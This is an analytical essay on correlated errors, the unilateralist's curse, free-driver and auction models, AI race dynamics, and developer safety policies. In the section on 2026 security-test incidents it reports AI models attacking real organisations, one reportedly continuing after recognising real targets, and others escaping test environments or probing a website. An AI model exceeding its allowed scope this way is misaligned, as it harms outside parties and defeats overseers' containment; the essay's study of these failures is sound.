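The best measurements of correlated errors are of the models, not of the people who decide what to do with them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. If this continues, the leading developers' models may become less independent of each other as they improve.

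Some of that agreement may come from the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. It traced some of the near-unanimous answers to flaws in the test, which people who saw only the scores would have mistaken for errors by the models.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) makes some allowance for this by comparing how often each pair of models agrees on wrong answers with how often other models choose the same wrong answers to the same questions. The study covered 38 models on ten sets of benchmarks. It measured how differently two models write by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. On a scale where zero means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance would produce, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least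 similar 0.086. So choosing models that write differently roughly halves the excess agreement.

Answering exam questions is very different from deciding whether a release is safe, but the results apply more directly where developers use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A developer that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent check than it thinks.

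The effect of shared staff and methods is harder to measure. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers across the industry train and test models in broadly similar ways. This overlap very likely affects what they worry about, but any figure for the correlation would be a guess.

Evaluators are easier to identify. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems. Four organisations with different methods are better than one, but if other developers choose the same four, the industry will have fewer independent checks than published assessments.

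### One contractor and four developers

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August, Hamit (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Someone following the announcements could reasonably have concluded that four companies had independently lost control of their models.

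All four had used the same contractor, the security company Irregular. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to one issue in a single test scenario. The models were supposed to attack a fictional company inside a simulation, but they could reach the internet, and the company's invented name matched a real web address. In fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, a model went after a real target.

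This is a clear case of a correlated error about safeguards. Each developer thought the contractor's tests were properly contained, and the same fault made all of them wrong. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode was largely a problem of managing a supplier, and that four independent failures would have been more informative about the models' capabilities.

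The shared fault doesn't explain everything the models did. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies, whereas Anthropic's Claude did not. If so, the same broken test led to different results depending on whose model was in it. This is weak evidence of a difference in safeguards, because it rests on a few runs and partly on Google's own account. Irregular thinks the incident reveals little about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have broken into such a poorly protected site.

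The claim that there was only one fault also comes mainly from one source, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) based its description of the damage on Irregular's investigation, and Irregular itself confirmed the link to the other developers. The later findings are consistent with Irregular's account but add little detail. In Bloomberg's November article *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended.

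Not every incident that summer can be attributed to Irregular, so replacing that one contractor would not have prevented them all. In the separate attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped the company's own test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The UK's AI Security Institute also found models from OpenAI and another developer going beyond the limits of its tests, but it had deliberately turned on internet access. In October, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* described three events in which agents probed its site during tests involving another outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs.

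Information about the common cause spread slowly. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, and OpenAI knew by early August that other companies had had related incidents. But when Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether the fault had affected other clients, it declined to say. Google's confirmation came six weeks later, after a newspaper report. ETV Bharat reported that Google had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked. In the meantime, a developer outside the group could not tell how many of its peers had trusted the same faulty test.

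*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, asks developers and evaluators to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly after an incident. The practices are voluntary. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer months later whether the tests ran on a setup that turned out to be faulty. If evaluators kept records of the setup used for each test, developers could find out which of their reassuring results came from the same setup and stop counting them as separate evidence.

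## What if actors have different aims rather than different information?

In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost 1 degree. All twenty want what is best for the world, so the one that acted has probably made a mistake.

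But the country that acts might simply be very hot. If its crops are failing, it may gain from the cooling even though the other nineteen countries lose, and it may know this. The unilateralist's curse would then be the wrong diagnosis, although observers could not tell that from the cooling alone.

The two cases can produce the same numbers. Suppose that five actors each know exactly what a step is worth to them, and that these values follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of them gains from the step is 58 percent, the same as the chance that at least one of five well-meaning actors takes a harmful step with V* = −1. Pooling estimates cut that figure to about 1 percent when the cause was error, but here it would stay at 58 percent because there are no errors to cancel. The step has a private value, so the others' restraint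 gives an actor who wants it no reason to hold back.

### The free driver

Economists usually worry about the free-rider problem, in which countries do too little about climate change because each would rather let the others pay for cutting emissions. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes the opposite problem. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C for a year or two, and aircraft could imitate it for perhaps $8 billion a year. Many countries could afford that alone. The country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, would then set the temperature for everybody.

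In his model, country i has a preferred level of cooling, xᵢ. If the actual level is y, each of its citizens suffers a loss of

λ(y − xᵢ) if y is above xᵢ, and (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if y is below it.

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1, and a value above one half means that too much cooling is worse than too little. Weitzman assumes that cooling costs nothing and that other countries can't undo it. Each country can therefore add cooling until it is satisfied, so the level ends up at the highest xᵢ and every other country gets more cooling than it wants.

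His remedy is a vote in which raising the level requires a share λ of the world's citizens and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. To see why this works, suppose that a share p of citizens want more cooling. A small increase saves each of them 1 − λ per unit and costs each of the others λ, so it does more good than harm only if

p(1 − λ) > (1 − p)λ,

which simplifies to p > λ. The vote therefore passes exactly those increases that reduce the total loss.

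Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, setting λ at 3/4. The table gives the total loss for five equally populous countries that want levels of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10, counting each country as one citizen.

| Who decides | Level of cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The country that wants most | 10 | 20.25 |
| A simple majority | 4 | 5.75 |
| Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower | 2 | 4.25 |
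| Nobody, because of a ban | 0 | 5.75 |

In this example even a complete ban is much better than leaving the decision to the free driver. The result depends on Weitzman's assumption that λ is the same for everyone. If the country that wants 10 faces famine without it, a vote that counts everyone equally will give too little weight to its need.

He also admits that he has no good explanation for why countries would agree to be bound by such a vote. The free driver has the least reason to join, because it already gets exactly what it wants. He thinks the problem may still be slightly easier than cutting emissions, since countries don't first have to argue about who pays.

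Voting is also a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, where it works by cancelling errors. A scientist who wants to publish and loses the vote has good reason to think she was wrong, but a country that loses Weitzman's vote learns only that it is outnumbered. Enforcement therefore matters more in Weitzman's case, because a free driver would gain by breaking the agreement, while an actor who shares the others' aim would not.

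### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. In each round, a team received 150 tokens and chose how many units to produce, at 4 tokens each. It lost 10 tokens for each unit of difference between the group's total and the team's own ideal total of 2, 6 or 10. Teams played ten rounds in pairs, then fifteen rounds in groups of six teams, two with each ideal.

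Everyone knew all these numbers, so nobody could overproduce by misjudging what the total was worth. In groups of six, a total of 6 would have earned the most tokens overall. The actual total averaged 9.8, almost exactly the 10 that two of the teams wanted, and those two teams produced 86 percent of it. The groups earned 82 percent of the tokens they could have.

In half of the sessions, the researchers also let teams cancel each other's production. The average total then fell to 5.97, close to the ideal of 6, but the groups earned only 34 percent of the maximum. Some of the loss came from teams paying to produce what others paid to cancel. More came from swings in the total, which was exactly 6 in only about 4 percent of rounds and was zero or less in 23 percent. Even the teams that had wanted the most did badly, earning 23 tokens a round instead of 115. If this carries over to countries,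 being able to undo each other's actions is a poor substitute for an agreement.

The experiment is strong evidence that people with known and conflicting aims behave as Weitzman expected when the stakes are a few euros. It is weaker evidence about governments, which can threaten each other in ways that students can't.

### Paying the free driver to stop

Those harmed by a free driver could pay it to do less. If two teams have ideals of 2 and 10, the second team would normally produce 10. Producing only 2 would lose it 80 tokens for missing its ideal but save it 32 in costs, a net loss of 48. The first team would gain 80. Any payment between 48 and 80 tokens would leave both better off.

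Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let another 192 students make such offers, which were binding. In groups of six, allowing any team to make an offer to any other lowered the average total only from 9.8 to 9.5. A simpler version offered a short menu of payments and production targets, and teams that reduced their production shared the money equally. This version lowered the average to 8.2, still well above 6.

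One obstacle in groups of six is that each team would rather let others pay. Reducing the total from 10 to 6 costs the two high-ideal teams 64 tokens between them, while each of the other four gains 40. No single team would pay 64 to gain 40, so at least two have to contribute. Teams also made many offers that were too low to accept or too high to be worth making, and turned down some good ones. Even with the simpler menu, payments took place only 28 percent of the time in groups of six, compared with 48 percent in pairs. Unlike real negotiators, the teams couldn't talk to each other.

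The students had an easier task than real negotiators in one respect, because they knew what everyone wanted. A company that expects compensation for holding back a product has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants to release it. Compensation may also attract companies that never seriously planned to release anything.

### When beating a rival is good news

Most real disagreements involve both uncertainty and different aims. In *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation*, Chen, Nguyen and Shum (2026) describe a cosmetics brand that wants to advertise to women and a beer brand that wants to advertise to men. Both bid to show an ad to the same internet user, and each has some evidence about the user's sex. If the cosmetics brand wins, the beer brand probably had evidence that the user is a woman, so winning is good news for the cosmetics brand. They call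 this the winner's bliss.

Their model has two bidders and an object that is equally likely to be of kind A or kind B. Each bidder values one kind at 1 and the other at 0. She knows her own preference, but knows only that her rival shares it with probability μ (mu). Each bidder also receives a signal that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Given both signals, the chance that the object is A is their average.

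Suppose a bidder wants A and has a signal of 0.4. Her rival's signal averages 0.5, so she values the object at 0.45. If they want the same kind, she wins only when the rival's signal is below 0.4. It then averages 0.2, and her estimate should fall to 0.30. If the rival wants B, a high signal makes him bid less, and she wins only when his signal is above 0.6. It then averages 0.8, and her estimate should rise to 0.60. For any signal s, winning changes her estimate by

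(2μ − 1)(s − 1)/4.

At s = 0.4 this is −0.15 when μ is 1 and approaches +0.15 as μ approaches 0. (At exactly 0 the equilibrium behind the formula breaks down.) The sign changes at μ = 1/2, where the two kinds of rival are equally likely. She is equally likely to win against either kind, so winning doesn't change those odds, and the good news and the bad news cancel because they are equally large. The effect shrinks as her signal approaches 1, since a bidder who nearly always wins learns little from winning.

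The same reversal happens in a sale. In the used-car example, the seller's willingness to sell was bad news for the buyer because both valued good cars. Chen and colleagues analyze a trade in which the buyer wants the object to be A and the seller wants it to be B. The seller sells when he has evidence that it is A, which is what the buyer hopes. At a price of one half, the two achieve 89 percent of the possible gains from trade, although neither sees the other's evidence.

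With only two bidders, the model leaves out the mixture of allies and opponents that most groups contain. If there are only two possible aims, at least two of any three bidders must share one. One way to extend the example is to let the chance of A be the average of everybody's signals, and to let the bidder with a signal of 0.4 face several rivals who bid as before. To adjust her estimate correctly after winning, she needs to know how many of those rivals share her aim. If one shares it and one opposes it, her estimate stays the same. With four allies and one opponent it falls by 0.15, and with one ally and four opponents it rises by 0.15.

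Echenique and Ho (2026), in *Winner's bliss*, allow any number of bidders but assume that good news for one is bad news for all the others. For example, if an oil company and a gas company bid for the same offshore tract, a survey showing signs of oil is bad news for the gas company. When a rival drops out of an English auction in their model, the remaining bidders can infer that the rival's signal was poor, which is good news for them. In Wilson's auction, the same departure would be bad news. Echenique and Ho think that most real markets mix the two situations, and they hope that others will model the mixture.

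Both papers also assume that a losing bidder gets nothing, but an AI release can affect everyone, including other developers. Few developers would want a release to cause a disaster. They are more likely to differ in how much they would gain from making the release.

### What a profitable rival's restraint means

Suppose a peer with ordinary safeguards weighs the common good against its own profit. It goes ahead if its signal Xⱼ plus a private gain Bⱼ is above zero. The gain affects its decision just as better safeguards did in the earlier example, so the peer's restraint has the same effect on a developer whose initial estimate of C is 0.50. The table also shows what the developer should infer if the peer goes ahead.

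| Peer's private gain from release (Bⱼ) | Estimate of C if it holds back | Estimate of C if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (release would hurt its business) | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 0 (no private stake) | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| +1 (release would be profitable) | −0.20 | 0.59 |

When a peer gives up a profit by holding back, its restraint is stronger evidence of danger than that of a peer with nothing to gain, because it must have seen something worrying. Its decision to go ahead is weaker evidence of safety, because it might have done so for the profit anyway. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about committees, where agreement from an ideological opponent is more informative than agreement from an ally. If a competitor that would benefit from a delay still calls a release safe, its judgment deserves more attention than that of the developer's own investors.

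The table assumes that the peer holds back only because of its evidence about C. But it may have run short of computing power, or its lawyers may have objected. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that some unrelated problem would have stopped the release regardless of the evidence. The profitable peer's restraint then lowers the estimate of C to 0.03 instead of −0.20. This peer so rarely holds back on the evidence alone that an unrelated problem becomes a plausible explanation.

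This matters even more for a company that cares little about the common good. If the profitable peer gives its signal a quarter of the weight, it will hold back only when the signal is below −4, which almost never happens. With the same 5 percent chance of an unrelated problem, its restraint leaves the estimate at 0.50. When a very selfish company holds back, others learn a lot about its business but hardly anything about the danger, unless the company expects to pay for the harm itself.

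A developer can also use this evidence correctly and still do the wrong thing. If release would bring it a private gain of 1, and a peer's restraint lowers its estimate of C to −0.20, it still expects a net gain of 0.80. It therefore still has a reason to release, even after deferring to the peer has corrected its belief about the harm.

### Telling aims from information

One way to tell different aims from different information is to share the evidence and see whether people still disagree. In Chen and colleagues' auction, bidders who learn whether the object is A or B differ only in what they want. If two developers stop disagreeing after comparing their test results, the disagreement was probably about information. If they still disagree, that is weaker evidence that their aims differ, because sharing evidence doesn't always end an honest disagreement about the facts.

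It helps to ask developers what they expect a release to cause, as well as whether they would go ahead with it. Two developers might both expect ten serious cases of misuse a year and still disagree about releasing. More test results are unlikely to settle that disagreement, because it is about how much the cases matter or who bears the harm. If one developer expects ten cases and the other a thousand, they can investigate why their predictions differ. A developer with a commercial motive may skew its predictions too, but predictions about countable events are easier to check later than a general claim that a release is safe.

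An observer can also check whether a company's position changes when its private stakes change but the evidence doesn't. If a company calls a release urgent for the public good, then loses interest as soon as a large customer cancels, it was probably not acting mainly on its view of the public good. The same goes for a company that becomes worried about safety only when it falls behind its competitors. A single case proves little, because companies learn new facts at the same time as their fortunes change.

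A longer record is more informative. If five equally capable developers differ only in their independent errors, the most eager one should vary from case to case. The chance that the same developer is the most eager four times in a row is less than 1 percent, so such a run is strong evidence of a lasting difference between the developers. That difference could be a commercial interest, but it could also be better safeguards or a habit of optimism.

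The way actors respond to experience helps to distinguish habitual optimism from commercial interest. An actor who took a harmful step by mistake should regret it and become more careful once the harm is clear, although this can happen slowly, as it did with Kagel and Levin's bidders. A free driver has nothing to regret, because it got the outcome it wanted. In Ghidoni and colleagues' groups of six, the teams that wanted 10 already had it, and average production stayed fairly stable over fifteen rounds even though everyone saw the results after each one.

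## Does the prospect of a less careful rival justify acting?

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The analyst Steven Miller estimated that keeping the arsenal in working order would cost more than $5 billion a year. Several countries, some in the Middle East, were interested in buying weapons or fissile material from Ukraine. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles, but they badly wanted nobody else to have them. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and both powers rewarded it. In 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, President Clinton added $200 million, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of debt.

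Weitzman's countries cared about the temperature regardless of who had changed it, but the harm from selling a nuclear weapon depends on who buys it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models such sales using an identity-dependent externality, where the gain or loss to those who don't get an object depends on who does. If buyer i gets the object, i gains πᵢ and each other buyer j loses αᵢⱼ. If nobody gets it, everyone's payoff is 0. Buyers can't protect themselves by ignoring the sale, since they cannot "escape to the moon."

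### Paying to keep the object from someone else

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an auction. A gains 2 from owning the object and loses 5 if B gets it. B gains 3 from owning it and loses 3 if A gets it. In a second-price auction, A bids 7 because it is 7 better off winning than losing to B. B bids 6 because it is 6 better off winning than losing to A. A wins and pays 6, which leaves A at −4 and B at −3. Both would have been at 0 with no sale.

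Neither A nor B made a mistake. If A had not bid, B would have taken the object and A would have lost 5. Most of A's bid is meant to avoid that loss rather than to gain the object.

The seller received 6, but it could collect 8 by selling nothing. It can tell each buyer that the other will get the object if they refuse to pay. A will then pay up to 5 and B up to 3 for the seller to keep it. Jehiel and colleagues prove that if every buyer would do more harm to the others than it would gain, the seller earns most by keeping the object and charging each buyer its "worst fear." Keeping the object is also efficient, because A would gain 2 from getting it while B lost 3, and B would gain 3 from getting it while A lost 5.

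A and B would be better off if both refused to deal with the seller. But if B refuses, the seller's rules let A buy the object for just under 2, which leaves A slightly ahead, and B has the same incentive if A refuses. The seller has to be able to carry out its threat. Jehiel and colleagues claim that Ukraine's strategy had some of the features of the best procedure in their model, but not that Ukraine issued a threat.

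The seller does less well when only the buyers know how much harm they would do. A buyer's willingness to pay depends on what it would gain and what it fears from others, so the seller can't infer from it how much harm that buyer would do and has to rely on the average. Suppose there are two buyers, the average harm is 2, and a buyer with the highest possible valuation, 5, would do harm of 8. In one version of the model, the seller still sells to that buyer. Similarly, an AI developer's eagerness to release a model is a poor indicator of how much harm would result if that developer released it.

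### When taking part makes a rival keener

In the early 1990s the French food company BSN fought the Agnelli family's group for control of the mineral-water maker Perrier, then proposed that Nestlé, a powerful competitor, should have it. According to *The Economist*, BSN's boss feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) starts from this story and shows that a bidder can sometimes do best by staying out, even though it knows it will lose something by doing so.

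To illustrate their result with invented numbers, suppose three firms, X, Y and Z, bid in a first-price auction for a patent that would earn any of them 1. X and Z would each lose more to the other than to Y. X would lose 8 if Z won and 3 if Y won, while Z would lose 6 if X won and 1 if Y won. Y would lose 2 if Z won and 1 if X won.

If all three take part, Z is willing to pay 7 to keep the patent from X. X has to pay about that much to win, and ends up losing 6. If X can commit to staying out, Z's only rival is Y, and Z will pay no more than 2. Y will pay 3 to stop Z, so Y wins and X loses 3 instead of 6.

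Everyone in this example knows all the numbers, so the winner's curse doesn't affect X, and X can't solve its problem by bidding less. If X bid less, Z would win and X would lose 8.

The same paper has an example in which the outcome depends on what the bidders expect. The patent is again worth 1 to its owner. Two firms would each lose 10 if the other won but only 2 if a third firm won, and the third would lose 5 if either of them won. In one equilibrium, the first two bid each other up to about 11 and both end up 10 worse off. In another, the third firm wins for about 3 and the other two lose 2 each. If each of the first two firms expects the other to get the patent unless it outbids them, both bid high, and their bidding makes that expectation correct.

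### If we don't, someone worse will

A developer that expects a less careful rival to release a dangerous model may reason as A did. That reasoning is strongest in the auction, where somebody was certain to get the object and A's purchase was certain to stop B. In AI, it is possible that nobody else would release such a model, and the developer's own release might not stop the rival from releasing one too.

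Let r be the chance that the rival acts if the developer abstains, and let d be the chance that the developer's acting prevents it from doing so. Say that the developer's step is worth −2 to the world and the rival's −10, and that the harms add up if both act. Abstaining is then worth −10r on average, and acting is worth

−2 − 10r(1 − d).

Acting is better only if r × d is above 0.2. More generally, r × d has to exceed the harm of the developer's step divided by the harm of the rival's.

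People who make this argument usually focus on r, pointing out how determined the rival is. But even if the rival is certain to act, the developer needs a better than 20 percent chance of stopping it. Only one company can own a patent, but two can sell similar models to different customers, so one release may do little to stop another. It might still help if it took away the customers who would have made the rival's version profitable, or led a regulator to require safeguards the rival couldn't meet.

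Under the correction for the unilateralist's curse, an actor supposes that nobody else will act, whereas the argument about a less careful rival works only if somebody else would. Both are sound in their own cases, but a developer can't pick whichever assumption suits it. If no rival would have taken the step, the developer has caused harm of 2 and prevented nothing. Restraint by capable peers is also a reason not to act, because it is evidence both that the step is bad and that r is lower than the developer thought.

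If the careless rival means well, its decision to go ahead is evidence that the step is better than it looks, which strengthens the developer's case for acting. In the earlier example, a peer with safeguards of −2 would go ahead only on a signal above 2, so a developer that knew the peer was about to go ahead should raise its estimate of the common component from 0.50 to 1.20. Release would then be worth 1.20 if a developer with ordinary safeguards did it and −0.80 if the rival did. But the rival in this argument is usually a reckless company or a hostile government, whose decision is little evidence about the common good.

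The argument that someone else will act anyway also depends on how many rivals there are. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of acting, the developer's release would halve that chance, and the harm is 10 whether one rival acts or several do. With one rival, r × d is 0.15, which isn't enough. With four it rises to 0.28, because at least one would probably have acted. With ten it falls to 0.17 and with twenty to 0.04, because the developer can no longer expect to stop them all. On these numbers the argument works for two to eight rivals, and fails when the technology has spread so widely that someone is practically certain to act.

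### When acting makes the rival more likely to act

The formula assumes that the developer's step can only discourage the rival, but it may make the rival more likely to act, by encouraging imitation or by frightening it, as X frightened Z. If a release raises the rival's chance of acting from 50 to 70 percent, the expected loss rises from 5 to 9. Acting reduces the expected loss only if it lowers the rival's chance by more than 20 percentage points.

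The problem gets worse when both sides use the argument. Two developers may each believe that their own release would do harm of 2 and the other's harm of 10, and that acting has an even chance of stopping the other. At least one of them must be wrong about which is more careful, but each will act if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to. No harm is done if both expect restraint, because neither acts. But if each expects the other to act, both will, and each will probably take the other's release as proof that it was right.

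### If the least careful deployment sets the total risk

Harms don't always add up. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and a second, better-guarded model gives them little extra. The least careful deployment then sets the total. With the same numbers, the harm is 10 if the rival acts, whatever the developer does, and 2 if only the developer acts. Acting is better if

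r(1 + 4d) > 1.

The table shows how good a chance of stopping the rival the developer needs in each case.

| Chance that the rival acts if the developer abstains | Needed chance of stopping it, if harms add up | Needed chance, if the worst deployment sets the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 58% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 29% | 11% |
| 90% | 22% | 3% |

When a rival's bad release is very likely anyway, a careful developer needs hardly any influence over it to justify its own release, which will probably add nothing to the total harm. But the developer also deserves much less credit for being careful. If both developers release, the total harm is 10, and the careful developer's safeguards have not reduced it at all. It could do more good by improving its rival's safeguards than its own.

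The argument that a release is justified because a worse model is already on the market applies much better to misuse than to accidents. If each company's models might escape its control, two companies have two chances of an accident, and the harms are closer to adding up. A developer that makes this argument should therefore say which danger it has in mind.

### Races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) is the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Let s be the winning team's chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

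Suppose everybody knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ, measured in the amount of safety it could afford and still win. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That is worth doing if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

so the leader can't be safer than s = Δ/e without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. If the lead is 0.2 and the teams regard each other's victory as no better than disaster (e = 1), the leader can manage only a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If e is 0.5, it can manage 40 percent, and if e is 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe. Less hostility therefore helps as much as a larger lead.

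Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The second finding seems to conflict with the advice to share information, but that advice is about sharing how dangerous a step is, which gives a rival a reason to stop. Information about capabilities instead tells a rival exactly how far behind it is, and therefore how much safety to give up.

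The model's assumption that the race has a single finish line and the winner takes everything looks dated ten years later. AI companies in 2026 release one system after another and share the market, so a developer that falls behind can catch up, and a careless one can do damage without being first.

A more recent description is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, though both would prefer that both stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to a petition whose signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone.

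The right game depends on what developers want. A developer that cares only about the common good does not want to cause a harm of 2 if its rival holds back. It would act only because it expects the rival to, so reliable news of the rival's restraint would stop it. But a developer that would privately gain 3 from release will go ahead even when it knows that its rival won't, and it is then in a prisoner's dilemma. As with Weitzman's free driver, only an enforced agreement would stop it.

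### Policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since July. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet.

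An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
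| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitments to delay cover the cases where the argument from a less careful rival is weakest. In the first case, r is close to zero for as long as the lead lasts. In the second, the rival's step would be no worse than Anthropic's own. Anthropic has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind. Even one such rival is enough to rule out the second commitment, which applies only if every relevant competitor is safe. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases, at its own discretion.

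A careless rival close behind makes r high, but the argument also needs acting to reduce the expected harm from the rival's release. Anthropic's case for this is mostly about influence. By staying near the front, it hopes to set an example, solve technical problems that others share and argue for regulation, which would make rivals' releases less harmful without stopping them. If its presence lowered the harm of the rival's release from 10 to 7, that would be equivalent to a 30 percent chance of preventing the release, and would justify causing harm of 2 if r were above two thirds. It is hard to know whether the effect is close to that large, and a company that wants to keep building has a reason to overestimate it.

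The old policy had a different weakness. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching a higher capability threshold could have forced Anthropic to take very costly measures or even pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A weaker promise that a company keeps may be better than a stricter one that it avoids by misjudging its own models.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change within Anthropic, accepts some of the criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he also writes that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replies that if the promise had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so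 directly in the policy, and that the change is massive. Mowshowitz also writes, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

The dispute is partly about honesty, but it also affects r. A rival that believes a company will stop whatever others do has less to fear from it and less reason to hurry, although a selfish rival might take advantage. A conditional promise gives rivals a reason to be careful, provided they believe it and no other company's carelessness will cancel it.

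OpenAI's provision applies later, after a rival has acted. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

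By then r is no longer in doubt, and d is zero because nobody can prevent a release that has already happened. If harms add up, relaxing the safeguards can only increase the total harm. The provision makes sense only where the least careful deployment already determines that total, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk in effect requires it to check whether this is the case. The provision may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

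### Slowing down alone

Developers' statements changed in tone during the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, still held that a company that declines to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers," but he also called building it too fast reckless and said that the industry must slow down. He proposed common limits among companies in democracies, followed by an attempt at agreement with other governments. His only immediate commitment for Anthropic was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on one point, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also thought laboratories could begin without waiting for legislation.

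Both companies have since slowed down somewhat on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and may wait longer if that work isn't good enough by then. Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model to make the next one more capable until 14 days after training ends. Amodei wants a law that would make every such developer wait 60 to 90 days.

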